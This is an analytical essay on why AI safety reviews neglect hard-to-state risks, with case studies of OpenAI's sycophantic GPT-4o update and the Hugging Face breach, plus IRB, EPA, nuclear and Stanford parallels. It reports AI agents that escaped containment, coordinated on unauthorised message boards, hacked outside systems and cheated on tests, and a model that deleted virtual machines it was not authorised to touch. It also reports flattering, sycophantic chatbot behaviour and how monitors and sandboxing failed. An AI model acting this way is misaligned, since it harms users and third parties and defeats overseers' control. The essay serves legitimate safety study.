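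Jones and Baumgartner's theory predicts long neglect with occasional bursts of attention, rather than a steady drift toward harms that are easy to state. In a burst, a previously obscure risk may get more attention than it deserves. Slow structural risks are at a particular disadvantage because they may never produce a single event that sets off a burst. If the time a committee spent on each risk rose and fell gradually with the evidence, that would count against the theory.

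### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations imply different outcomes if a company adds "gradual loss of human influence" to its standing list of risks and changes nothing else. If reviewers neglected the risk because it was missing from the list, they should start to spend time on it fairly soon. If the trouble is a lack of comparison, they will consider the new item but give the findings little weight because they can't make sense of them. If credit is the problem, they will do as little as the rules allow. If Kingdon is right, the item will come up at a few meetings and then be dropped unless somebody attaches a proposal to it. A company that made one change at a time could learn which explanation matters most in its case.

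Evidence from AI review gives good reason to think that ease of statement influences what reviewers do. One developer's employee told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content is easier to measure than their other topics. METR set aside most kinds of sabotage in one assessment partly because they had become hard to define, and Cohere excluded several risks because research on them was immature. These cases don't settle why reviewers would drift toward such harms, because none of them is a test of omission, comparison, incentives or agenda-setting. METR's staff, for example, had not forgotten about sabotage, since they explained why they left most of it out.

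### Does one worry crowd out another?

Neglect of hard-to-state risks is easiest to explain if attention is zero-sum, so that time spent on one risk reduces the time left for others. In public, people have mostly used this argument against warnings of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* describes such critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who wrote in 2023 that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

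Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how great their impact would be.

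Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the third, all the groups considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe.

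One result suggests that reading about catastrophe can distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, found a small and insignificant rise instead. The drop may well have been chance, but it is a reason to be slightly less confident that distraction never happens.

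*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, concludes more broadly that one concern about AI usually adds to others. That may be true of concern, since somebody who reads about rogue AI may become more suspicious of the whole technology and so worry more about bias too. Participants in the experiments could give every risk ten out of ten, so they didn't have to rate one risk lower to rate another higher.

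At least when time is short, reviewers who examine one harm have less time for others. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and spent them on sabotage of safety research. Its staff may have been just as worried about other routes to harm, but they had no days left to test them. The experiments give little reason to doubt that a tight deadline makes attention zero-sum, because they measured how ordinary people rate harms on a scale, which is very different from how reviewers schedule their work.

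Hoes and Gilardi also compared catastrophic harms with immediate ones, which is not the same as comparing harms that are hard to state with harms that are easy to state. Their study counts job losses as an immediate harm, but no test of a single model would measure them well. They also looked for evidence that catastrophic risks distract people from present harms, while critics of AI review suspect that work on well-defined harms takes time away from poorly defined ones.

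Other research on the public gives some support to the idea that concrete harms attract more concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups that have an interest in finding effective messages. People may also have responded more to how close these harms feel to their own lives than to how easy the harms are to state. Damage to relationships is quite hard to define and test, but readers can imagine it happening to them.

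Attention is less likely to be zero-sum over a longer period. A company that becomes worried about a new risk can hire people to study it while its biologists carry on as before. Money for one kind of test can also pay for computing power and software that other tests use. But if a company sets its total safety budget before dividing it, a new team will take money from the existing ones even over several years.

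An experiment on reviewers would have to make them choose between risks. Researchers could ask evaluators to plan a fixed 40 hours of tests on a fictional model, after briefing half of them on a new biological danger. If the briefed evaluators planned more hours on biology and fewer on structural risks than the others, the briefing would have crowded out the structural risks. The researchers could then repeat the exercise and let the evaluators ask for more time. If the briefed evaluators asked for extra hours to cover biology and didn't change the rest of the plan, the fixed budget would have caused the crowding out.

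## Have hard-to-state problems passed through review?

Two failures at OpenAI are publicly documented well enough to check whether reviewers missed a problem because it was hard to put into words. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Both failures happened partly because the problem was hard to state. But in both cases, some people at OpenAI already understood much of the problem, and what they knew either didn't reach the people making the decision or didn't change their minds.

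### The GPT-4o update

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users too much. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

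The update then went through the usual checks. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in these sessions, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

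OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It chose to launch, and the update reached all users between Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

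### Was sycophancy hard to state?

OpenAI's account describes three failures: it had no release test for sycophancy, it gave more weight to numbers than to its testers' unease, and it had not brought its research on related problems into the release process. The fact that the problem was hard to state is a good explanation for the second failure, but a weaker one for the other two.

Sycophancy was not especially hard to define or test. OpenAI already discouraged it in its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how models should behave. Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it could probably have done so a year earlier if somebody had made it a priority.

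Sycophancy may have been left out of the safety tests that could block a launch because those tests mostly dealt with direct harm by a malicious user. Sycophancy involves no malicious user. Someone asks for an opinion, the model agrees and the conversation seems to go well. Even a clear definition and a test would not have been enough to make sycophancy grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI was already extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

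The testers' unease is the clearest case of a warning that was overruled because it was vague. With only "slightly off" to go on, the company had nothing to compare with the last model and no particular harm to weigh against the good results. If a tester had said that the model praised bad plans, colleagues could have spent an afternoon giving it bad plans and counting how often it approved. The company would then have had a measurement of the problem before the launch.

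The numbers also looked more reassuring than they were, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and also used ratings as one of the trial's measures. If people tend to reward flattery, training would push the model toward flattery and the result would look like an improvement in the trial. More trial users would not have fixed this. A commercial motive may have mattered too, because a company has an obvious reason to launch a model its customers like. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much this motive mattered compared with a sincere preference for numbers, since both favoured the same decision.

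The third failure looks more like poor communication inside a company. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's mood or views. They could presumably state the problem well enough to study it. But their work was not yet part of the release process, so the people who decided on the launch had no results from it. OpenAI adds that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

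This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and no outsider has published a competing account of the decision. Still, it includes details that embarrass the company, which makes it more believable. In its shorter explanation, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and left out the testers, so without the second post the public would not have known about their warning.

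### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. Where it lacks good measurements, it said, "we commit to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good.

There is little public evidence on whether hard-to-state problems have passed through review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that the company now examines a model's conduct more closely before release. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI took records of real coding work inside the company, had Sol continue them in a simulation, and used another model to grade the results for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4. The card also describes individual incidents. In one, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find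 them, it picked three others without asking, shut down their running processes and removed working copies of code.

Sol showed level 3 misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines this level as misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. The company released Sol anyway, on the grounds that the absolute rates were low. OpenAI had promised to consider such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it evidently did, so the release doesn't break that promise. But the case doesn't show OpenAI stopping a launch because of a qualitative signal.

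OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of a possible "Critical" result in cybersecurity, which it tracks formally, so that isn't an example of testers' unease stopping a launch either. The company may have stopped other launches because testers were uneasy. A cancelled update can easily go unannounced, so outsiders can't conclude much from the lack of a public example.

### The breach of Hugging Face

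The second case began when OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. They got round both restrictions, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no customer data was affected at OpenAI.

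OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

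Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden answers by cheating, but they wrongly inferred from what they had read about the test online that OpenAI's scoring program would reject answers obtained this way. Most of the agents that gave a reason for attacking Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked, but the attack did not improve their scores.

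An internal research model did most of this. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a review tied to a launch date would probably have come too late or not at all. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (reported by Axios).

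### A tracked harm with an unexpected culprit

Cyberattacks were among the easiest harms for OpenAI's reviewers to state. OpenAI made them a Tracked Category, but made long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only Research Categories. The company had many tests for whether a model could hack, but gave less formal attention to whether a model would hack without being asked.

The system card for GPT-5.6, published two days before the break-in at Hugging Face, lists attacks on industrial control systems and international banks among its scenarios for severe cyber harm. The attackers it covers are states, terrorists and criminals. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, methods by which a user could reliably get past the model's safeguards, but the agents in July had no malicious user.

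The same card contains a warning about the agents' own conduct. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the institute's hacking tests. In one impossible exercise, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI classified this result as undermining safeguards. In hindsight, it resembles, on a smaller scale, what happened at Hugging Face.

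That warning was easy to state and included a percentage, but it had no threshold that would have obliged anyone to act. Reviewers also had some reason not to be alarmed, since GPT-5.5 had tried to cheat more often, in 15% of samples. METR had reported an unusually high rate of cheating on its own tests, and OpenAI suggested that this might partly reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. After the breach, OpenAI named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the causes.

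Two months before the breach, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) counted "evading the controls of a model developer or user" as loss of control. Naming this danger in a legal document evidently wasn't enough to get OpenAI to run monitors on a hacking test.

Even for the tracked risk, the threshold was hard to apply to the breach. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" ability refers to attacks using previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Fortune reported in July 2026 that experts disagreed about whether the breach met that description, because it was unclear whether the flaws involved were serious enough.

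### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. The table draws on the company's technical report and its public summary.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
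| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and closed the known gaps; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the tests, and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

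The response on July 5 is the best evidence that it mattered how easy a harm was to state. Staff found what looked like an ordinary intrusion, with a compromised service, stolen credentials and flaws they could fix. They dealt with these within two days and told the software's maker about one of the flaws. But the fixes didn't change the agents' behaviour, and by July 8 the agents had built a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the first board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating.

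In early July, it would have been hard to explain why it mattered that two agents were exchanging notes. OpenAI trains some agents to work together, so such exchanges are not a problem in themselves. Anyone raising the alarm would have had to argue that communication between agents with unrelated tasks could lead to something much worse, without being able to say what.

Poor communication between teams is a plausible alternative explanation. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The people running the July response might have had no trouble understanding this if they had heard it. Specialists had also researched emotional reliance before the GPT-4o launch. In both cases, the people making a quick decision apparently didn't use what the specialists knew.

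OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how bad it was to miss the warnings. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says they "should have".

### Was containment the real problem?

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI failed to isolate the agents. On this view, proper isolation would have stopped the attack whatever the agents were trying to do, so nobody needed a better theory of autonomy or of agents working together. Common Dreams quoted the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf as saying that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing.

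OpenAI's own findings strongly support this explanation. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it had not applied others that protect its customers. It also had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests with ExploitGym, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce how often it tried to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

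That last estimate is probably somewhat generous. OpenAI was describing the system it had in late August, after the incident, and it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour. A monitor from early July might have done worse. Even so, the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning, so a much cruder system would probably have caught some of the behaviour.

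Weak containment isn't the whole explanation, because the agents got out again after OpenAI repaired the containment in early July. The company also found that the research model had tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as one of its training runs went on. Some of those attempts had earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A mistake peculiar to OpenAI can't account for those hacks, though all three companies might have had weak containment.

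The outside investigation can't settle this question. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators were to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These excluded whether the safeguards were effective and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators spent six days on site and had no access to the research model. There was so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

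OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. One commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page argued that nobody should call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete. The investigators stood by their conclusions and reported no important removals beyond those they marked. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but the evidence on containment comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

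Weak containment was probably the main reason the agents could do so much damage. It explains the delay less convincingly, since staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet six weeks earlier. The weak containment was also partly a result of how the company understood the risk, because engineers build stronger containment and monitor it more closely when they expect a system to try to escape.

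### Judging reviews by their failures

Both cases are public because something went wrong, so they give a distorted picture of review. Testers may have felt uneasy about many other models. If they felt uneasy about ten updates in a year and only one caused harm, a rule to block every update that made testers uneasy would have held up nine harmless ones. If they felt uneasy about only two, the same rule would look very good, because it would have held up just one harmless update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account describes the testers' impressions of only one.

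Harms that are easy to state also get through review. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of a set of high-risk biology questions that a model ought to refuse, while the best models refuse over 90%. On OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, 94.3% of Sol's answers were safe, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also forecast a rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.

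OpenAI knew these figures and released the model. It had some good reasons, including extra programs that block dangerous answers before they reach the user. Sol was also less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. The reviewers measured these problems and accepted them, whereas GPT-4o's reviewers never identified sycophancy. An outsider who only counts the problems in released models would treat the two as the same kind of failure. To find out whether vague concerns fare worse, researchers would need to know how often reviewers raised each kind of concern and how often it stopped a launch.

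Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The alert on June 27 came from a test in which agents were supposed to hack, so the on-call staff should have expected roughly this kind of suspicious activity. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had handled that month and how many had turned out to be harmless.

Some warnings predate the breach by more than a year. After OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the concern that models would undermine safeguards and that this "might be hard to notice". Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to track long-range autonomy at the top level. But critics made many complaints about that framework, and with hindsight it is easy to pick out the ones that later events seemed to confirm.

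Both problems also came to light unusually quickly. OpenAI recognised the trouble with GPT-4o within three days, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion the same week it happened. If hospitals gradually lost the ability to overrule an AI system, no one would suddenly have to roll anything back, and the loss might never appear in a list of failed reviews. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about how review handles structural risks, which critics consider the hardest to state.

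A fuller record of incidents would help with some of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst. A log of only harmful incidents would leave out false alarms, so companies would also have to record the vague concerns reviewers raised before each launch, including those that proved unfounded.

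## Do other review bodies show the same pattern?

Hospital ethics boards, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), American nuclear regulators and a panel that reviews AI research at Stanford University have all given some important risks much less attention than others. How easily a risk can be stated helps explain this at the hospitals, and partly explains it at the EPA and Stanford. It doesn't explain the nuclear case, because engineers had already described the type of accident the regulators neglected and estimated its probability.

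### Hospital ethics boards

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve much medical research on people before it can begin. Federal regulations known as the Common Rule set out what the board must consider. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading academic medical centres and transcribed the discussion of 104 proposed studies. They read each application to see which of seven legal criteria were relevant but not adequately covered in it, then checked whether the board raised them.

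| Criterion | Applications with a gap | Boards that didn't raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for signs of harm | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Keeping risks to a minimum | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

The seventh criterion, informed consent, came up in 102 of the 104 reviews, and boards had questions about it or asked for changes in 92. If some of those applications had already dealt with consent properly, the contrast is even greater than it looks.

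Any board member can read a consent form and improve it sentence by sentence, but comparing a study's risks with its benefits requires judging what the study is likely to teach anyone. In an interview for Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Charles Lidz said that boards often take the benefit for granted, and that whether a study will teach anything is "a really hard question for an IRB to tackle successfully". Applicants avoided the comparison too, and only 13 of the 104 applications handled it adequately.

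Two of the criteria fit this explanation less well. A board can easily ask who will check the data for signs of harm during a study, but more than half of the boards that should have asked didn't. Protecting vulnerable people can raise difficult moral questions, but boards seldom forgot it, perhaps because the possible victims are easy to picture. Lidz also noticed that this concern could get in the way of fair selection, because some researchers excluded all vulnerable people and boards often didn't ask whether they had a good reason.

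Board members who say little about a proposal in a meeting haven't necessarily neglected it. As *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out, the proposal may be straightforward. Lidz and colleagues partly answered this objection by counting a criterion only if the application had left a gap. But they decided for themselves what counted as a gap, and a board's staff may have settled some matters with the applicant before the meeting. The researchers interviewed staff about this work and reasonably held that the committee itself should assess the criteria, but leaving a question to staff doesn't necessarily put anyone in danger.

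Evidence of what happened to research participants would help settle this, but few researchers have looked for it. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers on ethics review, and only seven of them studied participants.

Critics have sometimes made the results sound worse than they are. Boards raised the protection of vulnerable people in 87% of the cases where the application had left a gap, but *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists it among the topics that boards rarely discussed and cites the study as evidence that the system is "deeply and inherently flawed". Lidz told Relias Media that the discussions were thoughtful and serious, but "they just sometimes don't cover everything".

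### The Environmental Protection Agency

In 1986 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, asked his staff to compare the risks from the country's main environmental problems. About 75 managers and experts from across the agency listed 31 problems and considered four types of risk for each: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials. They estimated the risk that remained under existing controls and roughly ranked the problems for each type, without trying to combine the four.

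The agency published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. In an article for EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared them with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The table shows some of the problems that appeared in both.

| Problem | EPA experts | Public concern (place among 15 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste sites | Medium to low | High (1st) |
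| Chemical plant accidents | Medium to low, or mixed | High (3rd) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4th) |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low (15th) |

Allen reported that the EPA's priorities and legal powers were closer to the polls than to its own experts' estimates, though he called the analysis rough. In 1990 the EPA Science Advisory Board reached the same conclusion about the agency's spending, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The board had 39 scientists and other experts review the 1987 report, but it drew on the earlier ranking, so its conclusion is only partly independent.

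Allen's explanation was partly that people could blame somebody for a waste dump but hardly anyone for the air inside their own homes. Indoor pollution comes from many familiar products that people value. He thought global warming ranked last because its effects lay far in the future, it had many causes and few people had heard much about it. Similar features can make an AI risk hard to state, especially the lack of anyone to blame.

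Having a good test for a harm seems to have mattered less. People can measure radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground, at home with a simple detector. The experts considered radon a high health risk, but the public put indoor air pollution in general near the bottom of its list.

The agency also struggled with risks that were hard to assign to one programme. Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation complained in the same issue of EPA Journal that each of the agency's dozens of programmes concentrated on a narrow task. Acid rain and climate change crossed programme boundaries because they didn't fit the traditional division into air, water and land.

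The mismatch has other explanations, though. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, blamed detailed legal requirements, political and public pressure, bureaucratic tendencies and poor data. Thomas likewise said his budget had to cover the duties Congress had set. An official who spent money on waste dumps may have understood global warming well but had a law to carry out. Whether a harm was easy to state could still have mattered earlier, when voters and Congress decided which problems needed a law.

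The mismatch also doesn't prove that the agency was wasting money. The staff ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so hazardous waste may have ranked low partly because the agency was already spending so much on it. The newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News noted this in its summary of the report. To decide whether to move money from waste to indoor air, the agency needed to know how much risk the next million dollars would remove in each area, which the ranking didn't measure.

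The deeper dispute was whether experts should decide such things at all. The task force had deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly distributed, though Thomas acknowledged that the public cares a great deal about these factors. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. An expert who adds up the national damage will therefore rank waste sites fairly low. Someone who lives beside a leaking site can reply that the danger is just as great even if it has few victims, and a toxicologist has no special authority to say which view is right.

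Even the scientific part of the ranking was uncertain. Allen reports that every member of the task force was surprised by at least some of its findings. EPA Journal (1991) later opened an issue on the subject by asking whether the science was good enough to set national priorities.

The exercise did have some influence. GAO recorded that all ten of the agency's regional offices completed similar studies and that headquarters told them to request money for high-risk areas in the 1994 budget. The exercise also became what LSU Law calls a "cudgel" in the political fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections.

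The most interesting result for AI review may be that the agency's own staff ranked several diffuse risks near the top when asked to compare the whole list, although the agency's priorities looked very different. Reviewers at an AI company might also rank the slow transfer of decisions fairly high if asked, even if they had spent little time on it.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. A safety system automatically began pumping in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators worried that the cooling system was becoming too full and cut the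 flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had paid too little attention to small-break loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a reactor loses coolant through a small break, when it licensed plants. It had concentrated on large breaks.

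The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC issued in October 1975, was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident. According to the Kemeny Commission, the study showed that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones used in licensing and could have the same consequences. American plants had operated for more than 400 reactor-years by 1979, and the commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "should have been expected during that period". The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

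More specific warnings followed. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the operators made a similar mistake with the emergency water. The mistake did no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the leak stopped after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to respond wrongly. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also analysed the problem, and his work reached the manufacturer, the NRC and its advisory committee. Nobody passed the warnings on to the companies that ran the plants.

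This case is a serious problem for the idea that reviewers attend to whatever is easy to state. Engineers could describe the cause of the neglected accident step by step, its probability had been estimated, and there had been a recent near miss. The role of human error doesn't explain the neglect either. People's mistakes are harder to predict than a broken pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had covered errors of this kind, and the NRC official had warned about them specifically.

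The accident at Three Mile Island produced effects that the licensing reviews hadn't prepared for. During licensing, the NRC had accepted that hydrogen wouldn't reach significant levels in the containment building for weeks after a large break. In the accident, a reaction in the overheated core produced enough hydrogen in the first ten hours to burn or explode, which raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch. Regulators may have naturally assumed that a plant able to survive the worst break could survive any smaller one, and a large break is also easier to picture.

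Pigford, a member of the commission, agreed in *Supplemental View* that people had known of this type of accident, analysed it and predicted it. But he stressed that the commission had investigated only this accident and similar events, and that its findings gave no basis for calling reactors unsafe. The accident is also limited evidence about regulators' attention, because any calculated risks that they dealt with properly left no accident to investigate.

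### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Ethics boards have a reason to ignore structural risks even when those risks are easy to state. Under federal rules, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards also decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects. To fill this gap, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues set up a panel at Stanford called the Ethics and Society Review, which they describe in *ESR* (2021).

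Researchers who want a grant from a large AI institute at the university must write a statement describing their project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explaining what they will do about those risks. At least two panel members read each proposal, and the panel draws on fields from computer science to anthropology and philosophy. The institute releases no money until the review is complete. In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals, asked for revisions to 16 and eventually supported all 41.

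Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns about the 35 smaller proposals by topic. The table gives the most common ones. The last column counts only concerns that the researchers hadn't already raised.

| Concern | Raised in researchers' statements | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ordinary ethics board | 14 | 6 |
| Involving a wide range of people in the design | 13 | 8 |
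| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Adding the two columns shows that harm to society came up for at most 15 of the 35 proposals, even though the instructions asked about it directly. Unrepresentative data, participants or users came up for at least 18. In 14 statements, researchers wrote about matters such as participants' consent, which they already knew from ordinary ethics review and which an ethics board would deal with anyway.

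The instructions may have encouraged this. They suggested that researchers consider consent, bias and who was missing from the data, and gave the example of a healthcare algorithm biased against Black people. As in the experiments with incomplete lists of car faults, people may have thought mainly of the issues they were shown. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that researchers and panel members may notice some ethical issues more readily than others.

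A mention is also a poor measure of concern, and some projects, such as one on changes in sea level, may pose no real danger to society.

The panel could act on a structural risk when it arose in a particular project. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The researchers promised to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room. This gave the panel a specific commitment it could approve, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. But a school that wants to save money could still use the tutor without a teacher, and a different team could build one without that assumption.

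By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. Inequality and loss of privacy are harder to test for than bias, and inequality is partly a structural risk, so a panel with a broad remit can raise such risks regularly. However, the report's seven categories don't include general harm to society. They also differ from the 2021 categories, so the figures don't show whether the panel's attention has shifted.

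### What carries over to AI companies

The closest parallel to AI safety reviews is the NRC's habit of reviewing one plant at a time. The NRC called a safety problem "generic" if it applied to a number of plants, and the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC could then finish licensing a plant without solving the problem. An AI company also reviews one model at a time, and the slow transfer of decisions to machines is similarly generic because no single model causes it.

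AI companies have much less evidence than nuclear regulators, who could compare an estimated probability with hundreds of reactor-years of experience. Nobody has a similar record for a gradual loss of human influence. Three Mile Island is therefore a better guide to AI dangers that somebody has already measured, such as the cheating that testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol before the breach of Hugging Face.

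Deadlines differ too. A hospital researcher can't collect data until the ethics board approves, so a board with doubts can send the application back and wait. OpenAI's advisory group can't make the company wait. But the boards in Lidz's study considered about five proposals per meeting, while an AI company has only a few major releases a year and can discuss each one for much longer. The boards' 57% failure rate on risks and benefits doesn't predict how AI companies will do, but it makes it less likely that reviewers skip hard questions only because of a launch date.

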